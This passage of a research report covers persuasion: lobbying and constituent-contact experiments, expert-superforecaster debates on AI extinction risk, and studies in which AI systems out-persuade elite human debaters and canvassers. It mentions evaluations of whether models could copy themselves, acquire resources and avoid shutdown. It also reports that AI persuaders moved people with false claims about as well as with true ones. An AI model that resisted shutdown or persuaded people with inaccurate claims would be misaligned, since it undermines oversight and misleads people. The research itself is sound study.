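In the southern state, Camp and colleagues also had a member of the legislature's own staff give the same briefings to other legislators. Those legislators supported the bills 26.7% of the time, compared with 16.3% in the control group. But the staffer had by chance received some of the more popular bills, and adjusting for this reduced the gain to four points, which could be due to chance. A year earlier, Zelizer had run a similar experiment with the same staffer and found a gain of about five points, from a base of nearly 10%. Together, the two results make it fairly likely that the staffer had some influence. Legislators have good reason to trust him more than a lobbyist, who would argue for a bill whether or not it was good. *Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer 2018) studies two other sources legislators use, cues and group deliberation.

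Ordinary voters have had larger effects than lobbyists. In a 2009 study by Daniel Bergan, volunteers sent New Hampshire legislators an average of three messages each in favour of a bill. *Writing Your Representatives*, a review of such campaigns, reports that this raised the share of favourable votes by 20 percentage points. Bergan and Rick Cole later tested phone calls from constituents in an experiment in Michigan. *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan, 2015) reports that legislators who received at least one call were 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to support the relevant bill, regardless of party or how safe their seat was.

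A phone call from a voter usually contains less expertise than a lobbyist's report, but a legislator can learn from it how her vote could hurt her at the next election. These experiments may therefore have worked by changing legislators' incentives, without changing what they believed about the policy. The setting also seems to matter. Camp and colleagues cite a study by Christian Grose and colleagues in which lobbyists won legislators' support when they made their case to staff over dinner, but not when they made the same case in the capitol building.

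Each voter's message may influence legislators less if everyone sends one. *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness* points out that sending ten thousand emails now costs an interest group about the same as sending a hundred. Campaigns have flooded legislators' inboxes with form letters, and AI systems can now vary the wording of each one. The New Hampshire volunteers may have done well partly because three messages on one bill were still enough to stand out.

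Winning votes may also leave the law unchanged. Suppose a bill needs 51 votes in a chamber of 100. A campaign that wins over 12 members is enough to pass the bill if 40 others already support it, but not if only 30 do. Butler and Miller (2022) note in *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?* that many studies examine how lobbying affects individual legislators, but few link it to the final outcome of bills.

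### How often policy changes in Washington

The best-known study of final outcomes is *Lobbying and Policy Change* by Frank Baumgartner and colleagues (2009). They asked a sample of Washington lobbyists what they had most recently been working on, and followed the resulting 98 issues from 1999 to 2002. After four years, policy had not changed at all on about 60% of the issues. Most of the changes that did occur were large.

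The resources on each side explained less than 5% of the difference between winning and losing. Money may still matter, however. Rich and poor organisations often worked on the same side, which weakens any link between one organisation's wealth and its success. Two rich industries on opposite sides may also reach a stalemate in which either would probably lose if it stopped spending. Existing policy also reflects earlier contests, so a group that won its tax break twenty years ago now only has to defend it.

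Defending the status quo is also easier because opponents of a change need to win at only one veto point, while supporters need to win at all of them. Opponents often also have more reason to fight. A reform that saves 20 million people a dollar a year and costs one industry $10 million does good overall, but the industry will hire lobbyists and most of the 20 million people will never hear about it.

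Many proposals fail without anyone opposing them. Members of Congress introduce more than 10,000 bills in a two-year term and pass a few hundred. A minister who has time to push three reforms this year needs more than evidence that a fourth works. She has to judge whether it is better than one of those three. Similarly, a trial can show that tutoring helps pupils without showing which other service the city should cut to pay for it. Sometimes the savings go to a different department from the one that paid, as when a school programme reduces the number of people in prison fifteen years later.

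### When institutions move suddenly

These obstacles help explain why change, when it comes, is often large. In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Baumgartner and Bryan Jones describe policy as long periods of stability broken by short bursts of change, a pattern they call punctuated equilibrium. For years, a small circle of specialists, officials and interested companies manages an issue with little outside attention. Then an accident or a new way of describing the problem draws in other people. Committees, courts and agencies that had ignored the issue claim a role in it, which attracts more attention. For example, a friendly group of officials and companies ran American nuclear power in the 1950s, but by the late 1970s the industry faced hostile hearings, lawsuits and much tighter regulation.

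John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) adds that someone needs to have a proposal ready at such a moment. American drug regulation is an example. Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on the drug industry in 1959, but his bill stalled. In 1962, the public learned that thalidomide, a sedative sold mainly outside the United States, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. Within months, Congress passed a law requiring companies to prove that their drugs worked, although thalidomide had shown a different problem, that a drug could be dangerous. The disaster gave Congress a reason to act, but much of the law came from arguments that Kefauver and his witnesses had already made.

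A change of personnel can have a similar effect on a smaller scale. The Brazilian mayors heard about reminder letters weeks before taking office, when they had a four-year term to plan. An election can also replace the one person who was blocking a proposal, so an argument that failed last year may succeed this year without any improvement.

### Easy and hard cases

| | Existing message, US city | Tax reminders, Brazil | New message, US city | Lobbied issue, Washington |
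|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to agree | Usually one department | The mayor | Usually one department | Often both houses of Congress and the president |
| Routine already in place | Yes | In about a third of municipalities | No | Varies |
| Organised opponents | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Often |
| Result | 67% adopted | Up about 10 points, from 32% | 12% adopted | About 40% changed in four years |

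Congress and the federal agencies changed policy on 40% of these contested issues, while cities kept only 12% of the new messages they had just paid to test. The gap is surprising, even though the two figures measure different things and a policy change in Washington was not always the one a particular lobbyist wanted. One likely reason for it is that the Washington issues had people whose job was to keep pushing them year after year. The new messages had few opponents and needed little money, but after the trial ended it was often nobody's job to send them. A more convincing report on the results would probably have done little to change that, because most of the staff who remembered the trials already knew the results.

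## What happens when forecasters and specialists argue with each other for months?

Most of the experiments so far gave the listener a single result or a short conversation. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, has twice run debates lasting two to four months, which gave each side time to clear up misunderstandings, check facts and answer objections. Both debates concerned threats to humanity's survival. Although the extra time ought to have helped, neither brought the two sides close to agreement.

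### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The institute held its first debate, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting tournaments. The rest were specialists in particular dangers, such as AI, nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, or in threats to humanity in general.

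*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the main stages. Each person first made forecasts alone. They then joined a team made up only of superforecasters or only of specialists, discussed the questions and could revise their answers. The organisers then merged each team of superforecasters with a team of specialists, and everyone debated and revised again.

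The organisers promised prizes for accurate forecasts about 2024 and 2030. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they also designed the process to encourage written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate, so forecasters should have had nothing to gain by misleading teammates. But the most important forecasts were for 2100, which was too far off for anyone to wait and score them.

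The two groups disagreed most about AI. These were their median forecasts:

| By 2100, AI causes | AI specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe (at least a tenth of humanity dies within five years) | 12% | 2.13% |
| Human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

Karger and colleagues (2023) report in *Forecasting existential risks* that views converged only minimally, despite months of debate and millions of words. They call this a puzzle because the forecasters had an incentive to persuade each other.

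Some readers doubted that the tournament was a fair test. In *The Extinction Tournament*, Scott Alexander (2023) suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI before, and had too little time to absorb them while also working on a dozen other questions. Even the specialists may not have known them well. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like resources and self-preservation. If unfamiliarity was the problem, a debate about AI alone, among better-prepared people, should have closed more of the gap.

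### Eleven people on each side

The institute ran that debate in April and May 2023, and Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) describe the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They recruited 11 sceptics from the tournament, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1%. The other 11 participants were AI safety researchers and well-informed generalists whom they expected to put the risk of an existential catastrophe above 10%. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a million-year collapse of the population or the world economy.

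The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to state each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence would change their minds. Participants argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, each had a video call with someone from the other side, and both had to summarise the other's position. The sceptics also did background reading on AI risk, and most attended question sessions with specialists from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

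| Median forecast of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% |

The gap between the concerned and sceptical medians shrank by a fifth in percentage points, but by only about 8% on a logarithmic scale of odds. The concerned group's median odds were about 333 times the sceptical group's at the start and about 208 times at the end.

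Even this small change owed little to the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and none raised theirs. Three cited the response of governments and the public to AI, which had grown much stronger since OpenAI released GPT-4 that March. One cited discussions in the project, one had found that humans' record of wiping out related species was less bleak than they had thought, and one gave no reason. The median participant went from 25% to 20% because people had taken the risk more seriously than expected. If the three who cited such reactions had kept their original forecasts, the group's median would have stayed at 25%.

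Five sceptics raised their forecasts for substantive reasons and four lowered theirs. One sceptic started at about one in a hundred million, but also saw a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change that forecast, almost certainly upwards. The sceptic noticed that these two views were inconsistent, because a forecast should already reflect any rise the forecaster expects, and eventually settled on one in a million.

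### What a good question is worth

Rosenberg and colleagues also asked the participants to find cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. Nearly all had to have an answer by 2030. The group and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas and made forecasts on the most promising.

The crux that did most to bring the sides together involved METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. It asked whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Here are the answers of two participants, under the names that Rosenberg and colleagues gave them:

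| | Yael (concerned) | Blake (sceptic) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe now | 22.9% | 0.20% |
| Chance that the answer is yes | 31.5% | 15.0% |
| Risk if the answer is yes | 30.5% | 0.22% |
| Risk if the answer is no | 19.4% | 0.196% |

Yael's two possible future beliefs average out at the present one, as they should (0.315 × 30.5 + 0.685 × 19.4 = 22.9). The value of the question to Yael depends on how far each of them lies from the present belief, weighted by how likely it is:

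value = P(yes) × D(risk if yes, risk now) + P(no) × D(risk if no, risk now)

D(q, p) = q × log(q / p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q) / (1 − p))

D is a standard measure of the distance between two beliefs. It equals how much accuracy someone who now believes q expects to gain by using q instead of p, on a scoring rule that forecasters often use. With natural logarithms, D is 0.0153 if the answer is yes and 0.0036 if it is no, so the question is worth 0.315 × 0.0153 + 0.685 × 0.0036, or about 0.0073. Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would be worth 0.538 to Yael, so METR's verdict is worth about 1.4% as much.

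The same answers show how far the question should bring Yael and Blake together. They are now 22.7 points apart. A yes would put them 30.3 points apart, because Yael would react more than Blake, and a no would put them 19.2 points apart. If the chance of a yes is 22%, a figure between their two estimates, the expected gap is about 21.7 points, one point less than today. On the logarithmic measure that Rosenberg and colleagues prefer, the question closes about 5% of the gap. Yael and Blake were the median pair for this question, so a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant could expect even the best crux the project found to bring them only slightly closer.

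Part of the reason is that a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% must, to be consistent, see at most a one in ten chance that she will ever raise her estimate to 1%. She therefore can't expect any single question to be very informative.

These figures are also shaky, because people are not very good at predicting their reactions to imagined events. Concerned participants spent about ten minutes estimating the risk of existential catastrophe if two AI disasters occurred, the second worse than the first. Their median estimate was 37%. When the group spent about an hour on a similar question, the median was 17%. Concerned participants had often expected new AI policies to make little difference to their forecasts, yet policy was the main reason they gave for changing them. The psychologists McDiarmid studied predicted their own reactions much better, perhaps because they were imagining a familiar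 kind of result.

### Why the disagreement lasted

Misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of the disagreement. At the end, participants listed the best arguments on both sides, and each side's summary of its opponents' arguments closely matched what the opponents wrote. People can summarise an argument without understanding it well, and some participants still complained that the other side had misunderstood them. But the matching summaries are still better evidence of understanding than most debates provide.

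The debate also contained little new evidence. The sceptics had already spent months on these questions in the tournament, so many of the arguments were probably repeats. In science, opponents in an adversarial collaboration often run a new study together. Even then, *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* found that about 34% of the scholars it surveyed said their beliefs had changed, while 24% said they had not and 41% said it was complicated.

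Some sceptics thought the arguments were weak. The case for concern relied on several steps of theory about systems that did not yet exist, and these sceptics distrusted such reasoning on any subject. They said demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would count for much more. If METR or a similar group found the abilities in the crux above, the median sceptic's forecast would rise from 0.1% to 1%. There is no agreed way to calculate how much a theoretical argument should move someone, so an observer can't tell whether the sceptics were stubborn or the concerned participants had been too easily convinced.

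Each side also discounted the other's judgement. Among the questions due for an answer by 2030, the concerned group expected to learn most from whether leading researchers in AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) would halve their estimates of the risk. The median sceptic expected to learn nothing from this. The sceptics most wanted to know whether superforecasters would become more worried. Neither group was necessarily being tribal, because a change of mind by someone whose reasoning you trust is a sign of good new evidence.

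*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes a theorem by Robert Aumann that shows why this trust matters. Two people cannot disagree if they reason perfectly by Bayes' rule, start from the same prior, and have common knowledge of each other's estimates and rationality. The participants knew each other's estimates, so they must have started from different priors or doubted someone's reasoning, and both seem to be true here. The grant reviewers in Teplitskiy's experiment, by contrast, had little reason to doubt their supposed colleagues' competence, and often moved their own scores towards those colleagues' scores.

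The two sides' different starting assumptions are easiest to see in how they set up the problem. Sceptics tended to list the things that must all go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned participants tended to list the things that must all go right for it to survive. Suppose each list has five items. If each disaster has a 25% chance of following from the one before, the risk of extinction is about 0.1%. If each safeguard has a 95% chance of holding, the chance that at least one fails is about 23%. These invented inputs don't look extreme, but the results come close to the two medians.

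Much of the disagreement was about speed. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100. They also gave similar chances of a very bad outcome from AI within a thousand years, with medians of 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450. *Why They Disagree* (2025) found a similar pattern in debates about AI on Lex Fridman's podcast. Claims about causes and forecasts made up a larger share of the premises at the root of disagreements about existential risk than of premises in general, but value judgements did not.

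Low stakes may also have contributed, but nobody has tested this. The institute paid participants by the hour whether or not they changed their minds, and they will face no penalty for a wrong forecast about 2100. But changing sides could be awkward for a researcher whose job is to reduce AI risk or a forecaster known for caution. Philosophers' views were stable over eleven years, which suggests that disagreement can last without any special incentive when argument brings few new facts.

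Officials may not need to wait for the two sides to agree. Several sceptics thought their own low estimates were alarming, and one wrote that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity calls for the same policy response as a 25% chance.

### How the forecasts have turned out

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions and sub-questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) compared them with the forecasts. AI had progressed faster than either group expected. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

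| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The specialists had given each result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters had. If the results were independent, these likelihood ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1 in favour of the specialists' view of AI progress. But all four results came from one rapidly improving technology, so together they are much weaker evidence than that. They are still relevant to the dispute about speed, in which the sceptics expected a slow transition.

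These results are weaker evidence about whether AI will be dangerous. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate, and both were too optimistic about green hydrogen and machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air. Individual forecasters in both groups did not beat a simple rule that assumed current trends would continue. The institute also found no significant correlation between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about long-term risks, so neither side can yet claim that its record shows it is right about extinction.

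The institute has since begun surveying experts, superforecasters and the public every month to follow their opinions as events unfold, as *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts and 58 superforecasters estimated how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of hard questions in mathematics. In the eighth wave, the panel returned for the first time to a question from summer 2025, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) explains. Repeating a question can show how far views shift after a year of news, but not how far argument would have shifted them, because the panel has no organised debate.

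The 2023 project allows a more direct comparison of news and argument, since the same people were exposed to both for two months. By their own account, the news lowered the concerned group's median from 25% to 20%, while argument alone would have left it at 25%. Events therefore seem to have mattered more than argument for this group, though people can be wrong about why they changed their minds, and the project had no control group that followed the news without debating. The sceptics barely moved in response to either.

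### When sharing reasons helps

Discussion works much better on other forecasting tasks. Barbara Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned some forecasters to work alone and others to teams that shared information and discussed their reasons (*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, 2014). The teams made more accurate forecasts. The word "superforecaster" comes from this project, which moved its best performers into elite teams after the first year.

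Group discussion can also make simple factual estimates more accurate. Joaquin Navajas and colleagues (2018) asked 5,180 people at an event in Buenos Aires to estimate quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People answered alone and then agreed on answers in groups of five. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of all 5,180 original answers.

Two differences probably explain why discussion helped more in these cases. First, forecasters who share their reasons also share facts. On a question about a foreign election, one teammate may have read a poll that another missed. Second, forecasters find out fairly soon who was right. In a later forecasting competition that Rosenberg and colleagues cite, the average question stayed open for 214 days. A team that gets dozens of answers a year can learn whose arguments to trust, but the two sides on AI risk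 will have to wait decades to find out who was right.

Forecasts can also improve without persuasion. In the 2022 tournament, the median of participants' forecasts on the 38 questions was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts, because people's errors partly cancelled out. But pooling helps less when two groups are as far apart as they are on AI risk, because the result depends heavily on the method. The groups' final medians in the 2023 project were 0.12% and 20%. Their ordinary average is about 10%, while averaging the logarithms of their odds, another common method, gives 1.7%.

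## Do AI systems out-persuade the best human persuaders?

In 2019, IBM entered an AI system called Project Debater in a public debate against Harish Natarajan, a former European debating champion, on whether governments should subsidise preschools. Natarajan won, with support for his side rising from 13% of the audience to 30%. However, 58% thought Project Debater had done more to enrich their knowledge, while 20% thought Natarajan had. By 2026, AI systems were beating world champion debaters at changing people's minds, though in typed conversations instead of speeches.

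### Rough parity until 2025

In the years between, most researchers found little difference between AI and human persuaders. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found that the AI systems were more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. With a gap that size, a random person who heard from the AI would be more persuaded than one who heard from a human about 50.6% of the time.

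However, the studies differed considerably, and their average is a poor guide to what a good AI system could do, even at the time of the studies. Five of the twelve comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which are very weak by current standards, and seven tested a single written message instead of a conversation. When Hölbling and colleagues adjusted for the model and the topic, AI did much better in conversations than in single messages, but twelve results are too few to support such an adjustment. The human persuaders were often weak too. Hackenburg and Ibrahim (2026) point out that earlier researchers took their human messages from non-experts hired online, whose writing can be poor.

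Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, gave both sides a reason to try. Quiz takers earned money for right answers to ten questions, each with two options. Persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they had to argue for, which was wrong about half the time. The persuader was either another participant or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right, so the results convert easily into persuasion rates:

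| Persuader argued for | Correct with Claude | Correct with a human | Claude's persuasion rate | Humans' persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 82.4% | 78.0% | 41% | 26% |
| The wrong answer | 55.1% | 62.4% | 22% | 11% |

Claude's lead over the human persuaders shrank during the quiz, from about 13 percentage points on the first question to about 4 on the tenth. Quiz takers who had confidently kept to the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one followed its advice less often afterwards, and no more often than they followed a human's. Resisting a human's wrong advice in the same way did not change how often they followed a human afterwards. A second model, DeepSeek v3, clearly beat the humans only when it argued for wrong answers. However, the humans were not strong opponents. They wrote an average of 14 words per question, while Claude wrote 70.

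Reason's *AI Chatbots Might Already Be Better Than Humans at Debating* describes a 2025 experiment in which people debated online against either GPT-4 or another person. The opponent sometimes knew the participant's age, job and politics. GPT-4 was more likely than the human opponents to increase participants' agreement with its position. In *This House Debates AI* (2026), Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues matched Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model from Meta, against 20 experienced debaters in 100 written debates, each judged by five raters. The model won 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth of the 21 contestants by average score. Raters generally found it clearer and more confident than the humans but no more convincing or original.

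### Four experiments against experts

In *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tried to give the human persuaders the best possible chance. Between October 2025 and May 2026, they ran four experiments with 6,923 listeners and 295 human persuaders, for a total of 18,978 conversations.

In the first three experiments, listeners rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader, and rated the policy again. Each of the ten policies came with a drawback. One was to raise the state pension age even if more people in demanding jobs had to work into their late sixties. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics. The researchers did not tell listeners whether their partner was a human or an AI. The AI persuaders included OpenAI's GPT-5.4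 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. They were told to persuade mainly by providing information, the approach that earlier research had found to work best.

The human persuaders came from four groups. The two columns on the right show how far each group moved listeners, compared with the control group, and how much further AI moved them.

| Group | Who they were | Preparation | Effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
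| Random laypeople | 132 people from an online panel | None | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| Selected laypeople | 87 of the best from a four-round persuasion contest with 1,154 entrants | About 3 hours of practice in the contest | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| Elite debaters | 56 semi-finalists or better at major international competitions, including 4 world champions | 3 weeks' notice, 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
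| Professional canvassers | 19 fundraisers who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers | 1 week's notice | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |

The debaters also voted on which policies everyone would argue for. They earned £30 an hour, a bonus of about £8.50 per conversation that depended on how they did relative to the AI, and a chance at a £1,000 prize. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and competed for similar prizes, so lack of effort probably doesn't explain the gap.

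AI moved listeners by about 12.9 points, and elite debaters achieved a little under two-thirds of that effect. The gap between a random member of the public and an elite debater was 3.6 points, smaller than the gap between the debater and the AI. This fits the evidence from campaign messages that human persuaders and the messages they produce differ less than their reputations suggest.

AI was ahead on all ten policies, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Its lead was larger among listeners who initially agreed less with the policy (8.7 points at the 25th percentile of initial agreement) than among those who agreed more (3.7 points at the 75th). Part of that difference probably comes from the scale's upper limit, because someone who starts at 90 can rise by only ten points, whether the persuader is an AI or a human.

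### Could one exceptional person win?

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each person's effect separately, because group averages could hide a few exceptional persuaders. The first two experiments gave 318 estimates, including two each for the debaters who took part twice. None was above the AI's average. The highest was 9.9 points, for a debater, which was 4 points below that average.

The average debater held only about 18 conversations in the first experiment, so a few stubborn listeners could make a gifted persuader look ordinary. To allow for this, the statistical model pulls each person's score towards their group's average, which also makes it harder for anyone to stand out. Without that adjustment, three of the 318 scores were significantly higher than the AI's by the usual test, but about 16 would be expected by chance if everyone had been exactly as good as the AI.

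The model also suggests that people within a group differed very little. Across the groups, persuasive ability had a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, so roughly two-thirds of persuaders were within 0.7 points of their group's average. An elite debater would have to be about eight standard deviations above average to match the AI.

That does not rule out a rare genius, because a bell curve fitted to a few dozen debaters predicts extreme cases poorly. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the groups they tested. Linch sets a higher standard for the best humans, such as Bill Clinton discussing politics in person or Henry Kissinger at diplomacy. He also defines persuasion much more broadly, to include building relationships and shaping what large groups pay attention to. By that definition, he puts current AI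 systems somewhere between the median person and the median professional, mainly because their visible influence on the world seems smaller than the laboratory results would suggest.

### What coaching added

In the first experiment, the persuaders got no feedback on how far they had moved people, except that the selected laypeople learned whether they had reached the next round of their contest. In the second, 43 of the debaters returned and spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The tool let them reread their old conversations, each marked with how far the listener had moved, and practise against the AI that had beaten them. They could also read the AI's instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations.

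The debaters learned to argue more like the AI. They wrote 19% longer messages and made 54% more fact-checkable claims per conversation, up from about 3 to about 4.6. But they became only about 1 point more persuasive, and that gain could be due to chance, since the plausible range runs from a loss of half a point to a gain of 2.5 points.

Coaching narrowed the AI's lead from 6.0 points to 4.1. The 6.0-point lead is based only on the AI systems in the first experiment, and it falls to 4.6 points if based on the average AI system across all three experiments. The coached debaters' effect of 9.7 points was the largest of any human group.

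This result is some evidence that a lack of feedback is not the main reason human persuaders differ so little. Showing the debaters which of their conversations had worked seems to have helped slightly at most. But the feedback was noisy, because a listener's view can shift for reasons unrelated to the argument, and eight hours is a short time to change a style that the debaters had practised for about nine years on average.

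### Slowing the AI down

The second experiment also tested an AI with a handicap. Elite debaters had written about 54 words per reply and spent about 95 seconds on each, while AI systems had written about 294 words per reply and started almost at once. Over six replies, that comes to about 1,760 words from the AI and 320 from the debater. Hackenburg and colleagues call the rate at which a persuader produces text its throughput.

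The researchers made one set of AI persuaders match the debaters' pace, with an average of about 51 words per message and a delay of about 92 seconds. Models are bad at keeping to a word limit, so the researchers adjusted the word target every day, lowering it if a model's messages had been too long so far, until its average matched the debaters'.

Slowing the AI removed its whole advantage over the coached debaters. The difference in persuasiveness between the two was then 0.0 points, with a plausible range of about 1.7 points either way. The unrestricted AI beat the slowed one by 4.2 points, almost exactly its lead over the coached debaters.

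This makes Project Debater's 2019 loss to Natarajan seem less surprising. The speeches were timed, so it could not say more than he did and had to use the time better to win.

### Does the number of claims explain it?

Hackenburg and colleagues think AI wins because it produces text quickly, which lets it make more claims that a listener could in principle check. An automated system counted about 37 such claims per conversation (the "claim density") for the unrestricted AI and about 12 for the slowed one.

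Two other findings support this account. First, claim density accounted for 89% of the differences in average persuasive effect across the groups of humans and AI systems. The relationship is logarithmic, so each doubling of the number of claims is associated with about the same gain. An increase from 12 to 37 claims was associated with about 4 extra points. Second, human and AI persuaders did not differ significantly after adjustment for claim density.

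Second, slowing the AI mainly hurt the qualities that depend on information. Listeners' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they learned each fell by about 12 points. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how enjoyable it was fell by only 6 or 7 points, and they found it more human than before.

Neither finding proves that claims cause the persuasion. The 89% comes from comparing a small number of group averages, and those groups differed in many ways besides claim density. The handicap changed the length and speed of messages as well as the number of claims. People might take long, instant replies as a sign of expertise, whatever the replies contain.

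The comparison between the slowed AI and the coached debaters also suggests that the number of claims doesn't fully explain persuasiveness. The AI made about 12 claims per conversation and the debaters about 4.6, yet they were equally persuasive, so the debaters must have got more out of each claim or made up the difference in some other way. When Hackenburg and colleagues included the slowed AI in their analysis, humans were 1.4 points more persuasive than AI at the same claim density, a difference just short of statistical significance. Champion debaters may still be better at choosing facts or linking them to a listener's concerns, but lose because they can type so few of them.

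In the quiz experiment, Liu and colleagues found that the length of Claude's messages did not clearly explain its success once they accounted for other features. Its use of words such as "absolutely" and "completely" explained more. This result and the one from the debates may both be right, because a question with only two possible answers gives a persuader fewer relevant facts to use than a debate about immigration or the monarchy. But confident wording explained only a small part of Claude's lead, and people trusted Claude less after it had been confidently wrong.

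### False claims worked about as well as true ones

In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones. Some of the AI models were more accurate than the human groups, and others were far less accurate.

This is not surprising in a 14-minute chat, because someone who reads that a policy would cost £3 billion usually can't tell whether the true figure is £1 billion, and has to reply before she can find out. But if the claims that changed her mind were false, the result is closer to manipulation than to persuasion by reasons, even if nobody intended it.

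An AI system therefore doesn't need to lie to persuade people, since accurate claims worked just as well. Getting things wrong also does little to make it less persuasive, at least in a single conversation. This can change when people meet the same persuader repeatedly and can tell when it is wrong, as with the quiz takers who became warier of Claude.

### Raising money for charity

In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. After the conversation, each listener could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

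People who talked to the AI gave 21.3 percentage points (about 21 pence) more of their bonus than the control group. People who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 points more. In the first version of the paper, from June 2026, these figures were 17.2 and 6.4, which is why many accounts describe the AI as "nearly 3x" as effective. In the later version, it was slightly more than three times as effective.

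The AI's instructions told it to explain concretely what a donation achieves. Listeners also rated it above the canvassers on six other methods of encouraging gifts, such as stirring emotion and getting people to plan when and how they would give, and found it more empathetic. So its success did not come only from listing facts, although a listener who has just decided to give may rate everything about the conversation more highly.

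The canvasers were working in unfamiliar conditions. Their past donors had given an average of about £36 each, but here the most anyone could give was £1 that they had only just received. The canvassers also had to type, and someone used to talking to people may be much less effective without her voice, her face or the slight awkwardness people feel in walking away from her. The AI won by enough that it is probably better at raising small sums by text, but the result is weaker evidence that it would be better at asking for £20 a month.

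### How much remained months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited all the listeners to answer the questions again. This was typically ten months after the conversation for listeners in the first two experiments and five months after it for those in the third.

| Effect on attitudes, compared with the control group | Just after the conversation | Five to ten months later |
|---|---|---|
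| AI persuaders | 12.9 pp | 1.9 pp |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 pp | 0.4 pp |

About 15% of the AI's effect remained, compared with about 5% of the humans', so the AI was still ahead, but by only 1.5 points. In the donation experiment, listeners received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect on the listeners' donations. The researchers had not planned this follow-up in advance, and the people who answered it may differ from those who didn't.

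Costello and colleagues found a more durable effect from conversations that reduced belief in conspiracy theories, but they checked after two months instead of five or ten. Nakajima's survey of education officials suggests another possible reason for the fading, since the officials retained a bare estimate less well than one with an explanation. Someone who reads 37 claims in 15 minutes may likewise keep a general impression but later have few details to support it.

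The fading would matter little for a donation or vote made the same afternoon, but an official who decides months later may need to hear the argument again.

### Which comparison is fair?

In these experiments, AI clearly beats the best human persuaders when there is no limit on how much it can write, but it ties with coached champions when it has to write at a human pace.

The unrestricted comparison is a better guide to what would happen if a campaign used AI systems to chat with voters, because the campaign would have no reason to slow them down. The comparison is also fair, since recalling relevant facts instantly is part of being good at argument.

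The slowed comparison is more useful for finding out what kind of ability AI systems have. If they had discovered ways of persuading people that humans don't know, they should have kept some advantage at 51 words a message. They didn't, so they seem to be doing roughly what a good debater does, only more of it. But the comparison may understate their ability, because they were still following instructions to provide information, a strategy chosen for models that could write freely. Another approach might work better in short messages.

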